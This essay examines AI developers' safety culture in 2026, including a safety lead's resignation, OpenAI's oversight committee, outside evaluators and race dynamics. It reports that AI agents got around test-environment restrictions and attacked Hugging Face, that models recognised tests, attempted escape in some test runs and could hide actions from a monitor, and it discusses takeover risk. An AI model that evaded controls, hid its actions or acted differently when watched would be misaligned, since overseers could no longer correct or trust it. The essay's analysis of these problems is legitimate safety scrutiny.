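David Robinson knew far more than Coxon about how a developer decides that a model is ready. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He had shown little outward sign of leaving. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that he was still advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency on 10 September.

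In his essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, but wrote that OpenAI was hurrying from launch to launch and "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought it needed. He blamed a culture of extreme confidence in which people assume they can solve problems as they arise.

Robinson criticized OpenAI's reliance on iterative deployment. He accepted that the company "has thrived by trial and error", but wrote that a method that finds faults by running into them "guarantees periodic failures". He argued that those failures grow as the models become more capable, and that one may eventually be too large to learn from. He cited a warning by Paul Christiano, who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, that the rapid acceleration of AI could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible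 loss of control. Robinson concluded that "the time for trial and error is over" and that the industry needed "something much closer to perfection the first time".

Robinson cited recent failures as evidence. OpenAI had accidentally let loose the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It then tightened its controls, but in September another model got around its internet restrictions. 华尔街见闻 adds that Anthropic had acknowledged switching off some of its safeguards through a configuration error. Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying or preventing reactor meltdowns.

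These failures support Robinson's view of the culture better than his case against iterative deployment. They happened while the companies were training or testing models, and none first appeared after a public release. A defender of iterative deployment could say that they show the need for better laboratories and have little to do with staged releases. Robinson's best answer would be that OpenAI handled testing and release the same way, by building a barrier, waiting to see whether it held, and then repairing it.

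### Whether the argument needs an irreversible failure

Robinson's conclusion follows easily if some failures cannot be undone. Suppose, for illustration, that every major launch carries a 1% chance of disaster. The chance of getting through 50 launches without one is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 60%. A company can learn from its failures and lower that risk only if it survives the first serious one.

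If every failure can be repaired, the argument is weaker but still holds. Hugging Face recovered from the breach, but it had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. An attack that shut down a hospital's computers for a week would also be temporary, but any deaths it caused would be permanent. Developers would then have a strong reason to spend more on prevention and to compensate the people they harm, but not necessarily to give up trial and error, which most industries use for faults they can correct.

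How well a company can learn from its mistakes also depends on how failures grow. If each is a little worse than the last, a company that treats accidents as warnings can stop before it is too late. Robinson needs a reason to think that a small failure might not come first, and his strongest one concerns alignment. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that he argued current tests cannot guarantee how a model will behave once it is deployed. A model that behaves well because it detects that it is being watched could pass through many careful releases without revealing the most important fault. This worry is not only theoretical, since GPT-6 Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

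Robinson therefore had good reason to say that trial and error is becoming less safe. He did not establish that the point of no return is near, and relied on Christiano's well-informed judgment for that claim.

### Nuclear plants and airports

Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, "with layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. The September incident illustrates his point, because the automatic stop failed and people had to step in, which took hours. A plant with several independent ways of shutting down a reactor should not depend on somebody noticing an alarm and deciding how to respond.

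The history of aviation and nuclear power fits Robinson's argument less well. Airlines became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and regulators made the whole industry adopt the lessons. Nuclear operators changed their training and control rooms after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Both industries learned by trial and error for decades before they reached the standard Robinson admires. He also regretted the lack of colleagues who had helped a financial system grow without collapsing, but the financial industry's record of avoiding collapse is not very reassuring.

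The technical problems also differ. Engineers understand fairly well how a pump or turbine fails and can estimate how often. Redundancy works when the backup is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the part it replaces. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, unlike a worn valve, were looking for ways around the controls. If three barriers share a weakness, such an agent may have only one problem to solve. Computer security specialists are used to intelligent opponents, so they may have more to teach AI developers about this than reactor operators do.

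Robinson seems to have recognised the limits of the comparison, because he proposed two remedies. He argued that AI companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and that before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, researchers need new science to ensure that models "will make safe choices when we aren't looking".

OpenAI could start on Robinson's first remedy immediately by hiring people, and it would be useful even if he is wrong about everything else. His second remedy is far more demanding because it amounts to a halt on more capable models until researchers solve a problem they do not yet know how to solve. Somebody would also have to decide when they had succeeded. 华尔街见闻 reports that he expected the pressure for safety to come from outside the companies.

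### OpenAI's reply and its safety staff

OpenAI rejected the criticism. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said OpenAI made sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company was also strengthening the security of its test environments, working with more outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring, according to Gulf News' *AI safety debate intensifies as former OpenAI staff calls for stricter oversight*.

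Pusateri could cite recent examples. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a week earlier, at a time when it had also paused all training of its most capable models. Few companies have interrupted their main business like this. But the pauses in training came after something had gone wrong, which is the pattern Robinson had described. The cancellation is a better answer to him, because OpenAI found the model's faults before customers could use it.

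Meanwhile, OpenAI had been breaking up the structure that Robinson helped create. Gulf News, citing the Israeli business site CTech, reports that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in August 2026. The team had assessed the risks of OpenAI's models and developed ways to reduce them. OpenAI said the work continued in other teams, much as it had moved the Superalignment researchers to other groups in 2024. Such a change can be sensible, because safety specialists may have more influence when they sit with the people who build the models. But outsiders can't easily tell whether as many people are still doing the work, and the timing was strange, since the Hugging Face breach had happened only a few weeks earlier.

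Other safety staff left as well. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* mentions the earlier departure of Johannes Heidecke, who had defended OpenAI's faster testing in 2025, and the company's dismissal of three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The dismissals came about two days before Robinson's essay. They may have been justified, but they were unlikely to encourage the remaining staff to speak up.

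### Whether anyone can test such warnings

Sceptics often complain that no result could prove these warnings wrong. Coxon said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If it does not, he can say that the world was lucky or that people took precautions in time. Hubinger's estimate has the same problem, because nobody can rerun the decade, and one decade without an extinction would be compatible with a risk of 10%.

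The complaint is fair for the headline claims but not for all the claims that support them. Coxon told Axios that models' knowing when they are being tested was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Outside evaluators can check this and have partly confirmed it. Developers can also count how often a model tries to escape its test environment. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 tried to in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable. Robinson's argument is the easiest to test because he predicted that failures would continue and get worse. A couple of years of increasingly capable models without another serious escape would be evidence against it.

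Other sceptics see the warnings as advertising, because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares. Coxon anticipated this and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". The suspicion makes little sense for Coxon, who had given up his Anthropic shares, or for Robinson, who complained that OpenAI is careless. It is more reasonable to suspect the chief executives, who could call for a slower pace while continuing to train and sell their models. The best test of their sincerity is whether they hold back a model that is ready to sell.

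## Critics and evaluators given formal roles

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can hold back a model that is ready to sell. Paul Christiano, who thinks AI may soon escape human control, joined the committee in September 2026. That autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. People in these roles learn far more than outside critics can, but they could lose their committee seats or their access to the companies.

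### A committee with Altman on it

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, eleven days after Jan Leike publicly criticized the company's safety culture. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). It was led by four directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. Five of OpenAI's technical and policy leaders joined them, so six of the nine original members worked for the company. As chief executive, Altman was helping to review his own decisions, and Fortune (2024) suggested that his role could draw scrutiny after Leike's criticism.

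That September, OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body, as the committee had recommended (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Altman and the staff members left the committee, while Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, with D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone as members. The committee and the full board could now delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns.

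### What the attorneys general secured

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions that covered its Safety and Security Committee. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the commercial company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds.

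That last provision would let the committee stop a chatbot that worsened its users' mental health, a danger that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not cover. Kolter takes a similarly broad view of the job. "We're not just talking about existential concerns here," he told the Associated Press in *Who is Zico Kolter?*, an interview The Independent published.

Kolter also said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They mainly made those powers harder to remove quietly, because OpenAI must tell California before making any material change to them. The chair observes the commercial company's board meetings and must also receive the information its directors get. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists the promise of a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Robert Bartlett,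 a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

### Two delays, no names

In the Associated Press interview, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings are confidential. He had to answer in May 2026, when he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Many other times it had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the release. Kolter said the company had not pushed back.

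His testimony is the best evidence that the committee does more than approve what management sends it. But the public does not know which two models the committee delayed, why, or for how long, and so cannot tell whether it was responding to public criticism.

Neither model can have been GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI decided to hold that model back four months after Kolter testified. Beaumont and CBS News both reported that decision without mentioning the committee. The committee may have been involved, but once management had decided against a release, there was no release for it to veto.

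The committee's power over releases would not have stopped the Hugging Face breach either, because OpenAI was testing the models involved and did not plan to release them. The committee is also supposed to oversee how OpenAI develops models, but it can do this only if someone tells it about problems in time. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier escapes from its test environments. It also found no public sign that the committee's part-time members have their own staff. The campaign opposed the restructuring, so it is not neutral, but OpenAI could easily say whether the members have staff.

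Helen Toner's board had a similar weakness because it relied on Altman for information about safety reviews. Kolter's committee has more formal power over releases than Toner's board used, but it still gets most of its information from the company. At the trial, Taylor said that the commercial company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", although the nonprofit is supposed to oversee the company. California's lawsuit of November 2026 also names the nonprofit as a defendant.

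### Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and the committee on 9 September 2026, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the day before. Christiano is a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board.

His appointment helped OpenAI meet the states' conditions, which gave it until late October to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. The two people it had added in July did not qualify because they also sat on the for-profit company's board. OpenAI could have filled the seat with someone less worried about its work.

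Christiano also remained a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but the government can no longer ask one of its most experienced advisers about evaluating models.

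In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) gave the warning about an irreversible loss of control that David Robinson later cited. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and described these figures as subjective beliefs. He argued that AI systems might soon do all the work of AI research, and that each improvement would then produce better researchers. Within six months, this could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade had. He also argued that developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, which might lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done.

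Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But he said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His own work on the committee is hard to judge that way because its proceedings are secret.

Some readers of the forum where Christiano posted the statement thought the appointment would compromise him. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote that such ties had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave with low integrity. Another said Christiano had presumably signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement in 2021 and never mentioned it publicly. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and said he no longer owned any OpenAI equity. Another commenter, who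 had shared this concern, found his explanation reasonable. Yet another thought it sensible for some people to give up their public voice to influence a powerful institution, as long as others stayed independent.

Christiano continued to speak publicly. On 9 November, in the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that even the American president could not stop them. He thought the odds would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expected them to be more careful than that, but still considered the risk "exceptionally high" with realistic policies. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives the full text of the lecture.

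Christiano was speaking for himself, not for the Foundation. After two months on the board, he used stronger language than he had in September, but he did not update his 15% estimate, so it is unclear how much his view of the overall risk had changed. He also put the chance that AI research would keep accelerating at about two thirds, up from a half, according to Infobae.

### Why Christiano was welcome and Toner was not

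Christiano told an audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of their deaths. OpenAI's Foundation had already praised him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". Toner's criticism in 2023 was much milder than Christiano's, but Altman reportedly tried to have her removed after it.

OpenAI's position had changed considerably since Toner's paper. By the autumn of 2026 Altman was also calling for a slower pace, so Christiano's warning was less awkward for him than the paper had been. Christiano also spoke mainly about the industry, whereas Toner had compared a particular OpenAI launch unfavourably with a rival's conduct.

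Power probably mattered as well. Toner had one of six votes on the board that dismissed Altman. Christiano is on a larger board, where Altman's position seems secure. Christiano would also be harder to remove, because OpenAI would have to find another director to meet the states' conditions.

OpenAI has therefore shown that it can tolerate a director who issues general warnings. It is less clear how it would treat one who publicly opposed a release. GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days after the first lecture, and it was OpenAI's first public model rated High in AI self-improvement, the ability that worried Christiano most. He sat on the committee that could have delayed it. He may have been satisfied with the safeguards, or he may have objected and lost the argument, but confidentiality prevents outsiders from finding out.

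### Evaluators move in

Developers had used outside evaluators for years, mostly on informal terms. METR used to receive some non-public access and free computing credits, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. By early 2026 the arrangements were more systematic. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each company, but the company still had to approve any non-public information that METR disclosed.

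OpenAI tried something closer that summer. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and kept their laptops there. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose whether OpenAI had redacted it.

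On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to bring evaluators into the company, and Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. In negotiations as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

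Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes a three-tier system, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in the lowest tier and needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower agreements for four organisations. Apollo Research is to place six people at the company for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training. OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, which it signed in September.

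The table compares the main terms, drawing on NDTV, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, thezvi and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, but without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, data and researchers, depending on the assessment; no internal Slack messages |
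| Choice of questions | METR can examine risks, incidents and company practices | Agreed in advance; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their own findings, but Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion; OpenAI can also request a delay |
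| Funding | Evaluators must not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially | OpenAI supplies computing power for Apollo's and Transluce's tests |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can give the bank orders, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can only publish what it finds.

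Anthropic's terms are better for an evaluator than OpenAI's. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague. At OpenAI, Apollo's staff can speak freely only with people the company has approved. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that interviews with employees help evaluators find their "blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

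Tomek Korbak was blunter, calling Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach, until OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers. He has reason to resent OpenAI, but he had defended its account of Astra's design only weeks before his dismissal, and he is right that these agreements fall short of what Altman promised.

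The narrow choice of questions may matter even more than the restrictions on access. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour that would include internal incidents, but OpenAI agreed to one training run for the first phase. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and thezvi points out that none of the four organisations is checking this.

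### Better information or softer criticism

Access can make criticism better informed. Ryan Greenblatt criticized the design of GPT-6 Astra from a press report alone. The researchers who visited OpenAI that summer could read the monitoring code and found a flaw that nobody could have found from a system card. They also said publicly that they had not verified OpenAI's repairs, which suggests that their access had not made them especially deferential.

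But evaluators who want to return have a reason to choose their words carefully. Anthropic and OpenAI decide whom to admit, and an evaluator that accepts narrow terms may get work that a more demanding one would lose. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information cited by thezvi. Goodfire reportedly declined. METR is less dependent on any one developer. It says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but its staff still need a developer's permission to work on site.

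Confidentiality can also limit what evaluators tell the public, however frank or courageous they are. Christiano complained in his second lecture that three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic studying private data on how quickly AI research was accelerating. According to Infobae, they reached a conclusion similar to his but could not publish the results.

Future incidents should help show which problem is more serious. When a company next discloses a dangerous failure, outsiders can check whether evaluators were working there at the time and what they reported. If the evaluators had seen the evidence and been free to publish it, but played it down, that would suggest their dependence had made them less critical. If the company had kept the evidence outside their assignment, the problem would be the terms they worked under.

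METR's work at both companies offers another comparison. If its reports are equally frank but leave more questions unanswered at OpenAI, that would suggest the narrower terms there limited what it could find. If both reports are mild about faults that government testers describe as serious, METR's dependence on the companies becomes a more likely explanation. What happens after an unfavourable report will also be informative. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, and METR's second assessment still depends on an agreement about its scope.

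The committee's influence would be easier to judge if OpenAI named the two delayed models and explained the delays. If the models have since come out, most of the reasons for secrecy have presumably expired. OpenAI's agreement with California already requires an annual public report on its mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to include every delay the committee has ordered.

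## What the critics argue about speed, and the replies

Critics who say a developer is moving too fast can mean at least five different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. For example, a company may test a model for months but publish nothing about the tests, or keep all its promises and still push its rivals to hurry.

### Five complaints about speed

The most common complaint is that testers had too little time to find a model's dangers. A short schedule alone does not prove this. Better evidence would be a serious fault that testers found only late, or one that users found soon after launch and that another month of testing would probably have caught. GPT-4's testers made such late discoveries. In 2026, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic similarly discovered oversights late in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate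 what the model could do. Anthropic decided not to release that model generally, but a company in more of a hurry might have released it before finding the oversights. For GPT-4o and o3, the evidence shows that testers had little time, but not that they missed a catastrophic danger.

A launch can also make rivals hurry, even if the product is safe. To show this, a critic needs evidence that rivals changed their schedules or reviews in response to the launch, and some reason to think they would not have done so anyway. The best case is ChatGPT. Google sped up its internal reviews after the launch, but the support for thinking it would not have done so anyway is weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

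Broken commitments are the easiest complaint to prove, because a critic needs only the promise and a record of what the company did. Examples include the computing power that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team and the missing risk tiers for GPT-6 Astra. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, accuses Anthropic of breaking a timing rule in its own safety policy. Such failures are weak evidence of how dangerous a model is, but they matter because outsiders have to rely on voluntary promises wherever no law applies.

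Some critics complain that the public lacks the evidence to judge whether a system is safe. They need to show only that the company published no results, as with GPT-4.1 and, for six weeks, Grok 4, not that the system is dangerous. Steven Adler's request for regular figures on ChatGPT users' mental health was a complaint of this kind. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, explained in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) how missing information can make products less safe. Customers who cannot tell how risky a system is will not pay more for a safer one, so its developer has less reason to invest in safety.

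David Robinson's complaint, that developers can no longer safely learn from failures after release, is mainly about the future. The Hugging Face breach is the best evidence so far that failures are growing more serious. Nobody has evidence of a failure too large to recover from, and waiting for such a failure would defeat the purpose of the warning. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that a "wait and see" strategy was especially worrying if failures could be irreversible.

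The critics have proved that developers broke several promises and that some reports were missing. Their claims about irreversible failures and races between developers are more important, but rely more on argument than on documented cases.

### A race between two developers

The argument about rivals is easier to examine with numbers. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to wait for more safety work or rush a model out. The table shows each developer's result in arbitrary units, with A's first.

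| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A rushes** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by waiting and 5 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by rushing. Rushing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had waited.

In July 2026, employees at AI developers who wanted a slower pace said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this with a term from game theory, the prisoner's dilemma.

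Public criticism could change the result by damaging the reputation of any developer that rushes, which lowers its payoff by some amount c. When B waits, A now gets 5 − c by rushing and 4 by waiting. When B rushes, A gets 2 − c by rushing and 1 by waiting. In both cases, waiting is better for A only if c is above 1. If c is 0.9, A still does better by rushing, although it gets less than it would have without the criticism.

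This assumes that critics always notice an unsafe developer. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which others may or may not discover one at each step. If the chance of discovery in the two-developer example is one in four, the damage to a developer's reputation must exceed 4 to deter it.

Blame may also be lighter when everybody rushes. For example, a developer might lose 1.5 if it rushes alone but only 0.5 if both rush. If the other developer waits, rushing then brings 3.5 and waiting brings 4. If the other rushes, rushing brings 1.5 and waiting brings 1. Each developer now does best by doing what the other does, so A should wait if it thinks B is more likely to wait than to rush. Trust is one of five factors that Askell and colleagues thought would help companies cooperate. The others are larger gains from cooperating, smaller losses for a company that shows restraint alone, smaller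 gains from taking advantage of another company's restraint, and a worse outcome if nobody cooperates.

Criticism can backfire if only one developer cares about it. Suppose criticism lowers A's payoff from rushing by 1.5 but doesn't affect B's. B rushes whatever A does. A then waits, because it gets 1 by waiting and would get only 0.5 by rushing. The critics have slowed A down, and B takes the lead with a payoff of 5.

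### What the example leaves out

Real developers can choose among many levels of caution. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which each competitor picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety means slower development, and the risk of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. Each competitor can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to do the same. According to Askell and colleagues, the leader in this model takes more risks when a competitor is close behind.

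The example also has only one round. Companies that deal with each other for years can build trust or retaliate, so Askell and colleagues warned that one-round games make cooperation look harder than it is.

The risk of a disaster that would ruin both companies can also give them a reason to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading company gets ahead of the safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. They race when that risk is low. At high risk, racing is no longer stable, and they can slow down out of self-interest. At levels in between, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because each can build a lead before the other reacts. Transparency could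 therefore reassure rivals as well as inform customers.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a numerical example of a race between three developers. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule designed to serve their joint interests would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

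Gan's comparisons are more useful than the totals. In Gan's model, if one developer adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the safety benefit. Each developer also races harder when there are more of them. The White House Accord, the voluntary agreement of September 2026, does not slow the race in the model because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

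People do not always calculate like the companies in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants race each other, choosing a safe or an unsafe move in each round. The unsafe move paid more and advanced them 1.5 steps instead of 1, but it added to their risk of a setback if they won or tied. Participants chose it about as often when that risk could reach 90% as when it could reach only 60%.

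Participants responded more to their opponent's behaviour. They were more likely to choose the unsafe move if the opponent had just done so, and weaker evidence suggested that falling behind had a similar effect. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and the 338 people they analysed were not running AI companies. Still, the results suggest that seeing a rival slow down may do more to slow a developer than a warning about danger would.

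Customers may also reward caution. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes businesses that build products on an AI model and bear some of the cost when it is unsafe. The developer can charge these businesses more for a safer model, so it has a commercial reason to invest in safety. This incentive works best when the customer suffers the harm. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the breach, so it could not have paid for a safer model.

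Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain from being first, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible reason was that regulation, lawsuits and market pressure make safety failures expensive. In the two-developer example, these would raise c for both companies, even if neither cared about its reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes compulsory insurance for frontier developers, with insurers enforcing minimum precautions.

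### The case for releasing early

Developers' best answer to the complaint about testing time is that real use reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the strongest recent example. The company allowed limited internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods, and the model got around restrictions in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that could follow a series of actions and stop the session. When the company recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged the rest to be minor. It then restored limited access.

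More time with the old tests would probably not have revealed these faults. But OpenAI found them while it was watching the model closely and could switch it off. The example is therefore a good argument for widening access slowly, but a much weaker one for launching to hundreds of millions of people, some of whom will get hurt before the company notices a problem.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought iterative deployment worked best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI could always do so (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). If a new model differs greatly from the last, experience with the last one may be a poor guide to the new one.

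Gradual release is also meant to give society time to adapt. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls steady improvement an advantage for safety because people can experience each system and adjust to it. This argument has some merit, because a developer that trained ever stronger models in secret would leave the public badly prepared when one appeared. But people need time between releases as well as access to the models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks apart, which is hardly enough time for a school to rewrite its homework rules, let alone for a legislature to pass a law.

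The most common objection to slowing down is that a less careful developer, or China, would take the lead. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This is a serious objection to a long halt by American companies alone, but it is much weaker against a few more weeks of testing, unless their lead is only that long, and it does not justify releasing a model without a system card.

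Many people inside the companies accept the objection and conclude that governments should set a common pace. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI did not want to wait for that, and hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). But companies do not always support the rules that would make restraint safer for them. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for compulsory outside audits.

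Some critics also treat the companies' warnings as publicity. Quartz wrote that Dario Amodei delivered his January 2026 essay on AI risk "from a podium built out of venture capital". The AI Daily Brief reported that critics of the July letter on pacing AI accused its signatories of virtue signalling and of seeking rules that would protect established companies. A commercial motive does not make a warning false. More useful questions are whether the company gave anything up, which would suggest it was sincere, and whether outsiders can confirm the danger. OpenAI faced both questions in 2019, when critics thought it was being too cautious.

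### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explained that people might use the full model to produce fake news and spam or impersonate others. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but wanted to give the field more time to discuss the implications. In May it switched to what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions until the full model came out in November.

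According to CSET, many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI was trying to attract attention and complained that they could not properly check its work. People in AI policy mostly approved. The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists before publishing its research, and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed.

By August, OpenAI had found no attempts to use GPT-2 maliciously, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Other researchers had reproduced the model. One of them, Vanya Cohen, argued that withholding it mainly slowed work on countermeasures, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting text they had generated.

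The critics were right that GPT-2 would prove fairly harmless and that OpenAI could not keep the technology to itself for long. But some researchers copied OpenAI's caution. In its six-month follow-up, OpenAI noted that Hugging Face had decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and that the developers of Grover, a similar system, had held back its larger versions. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, had planned to publish his own copy of GPT-2 in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and others. Their restraint was the opposite of a race to the bottom, although none of them was giving up a product worth billions of dollars.

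Six years later, OpenAI partly agreed with its earlier critics. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" at a time when it expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump. It now expected continuous progress, in which developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

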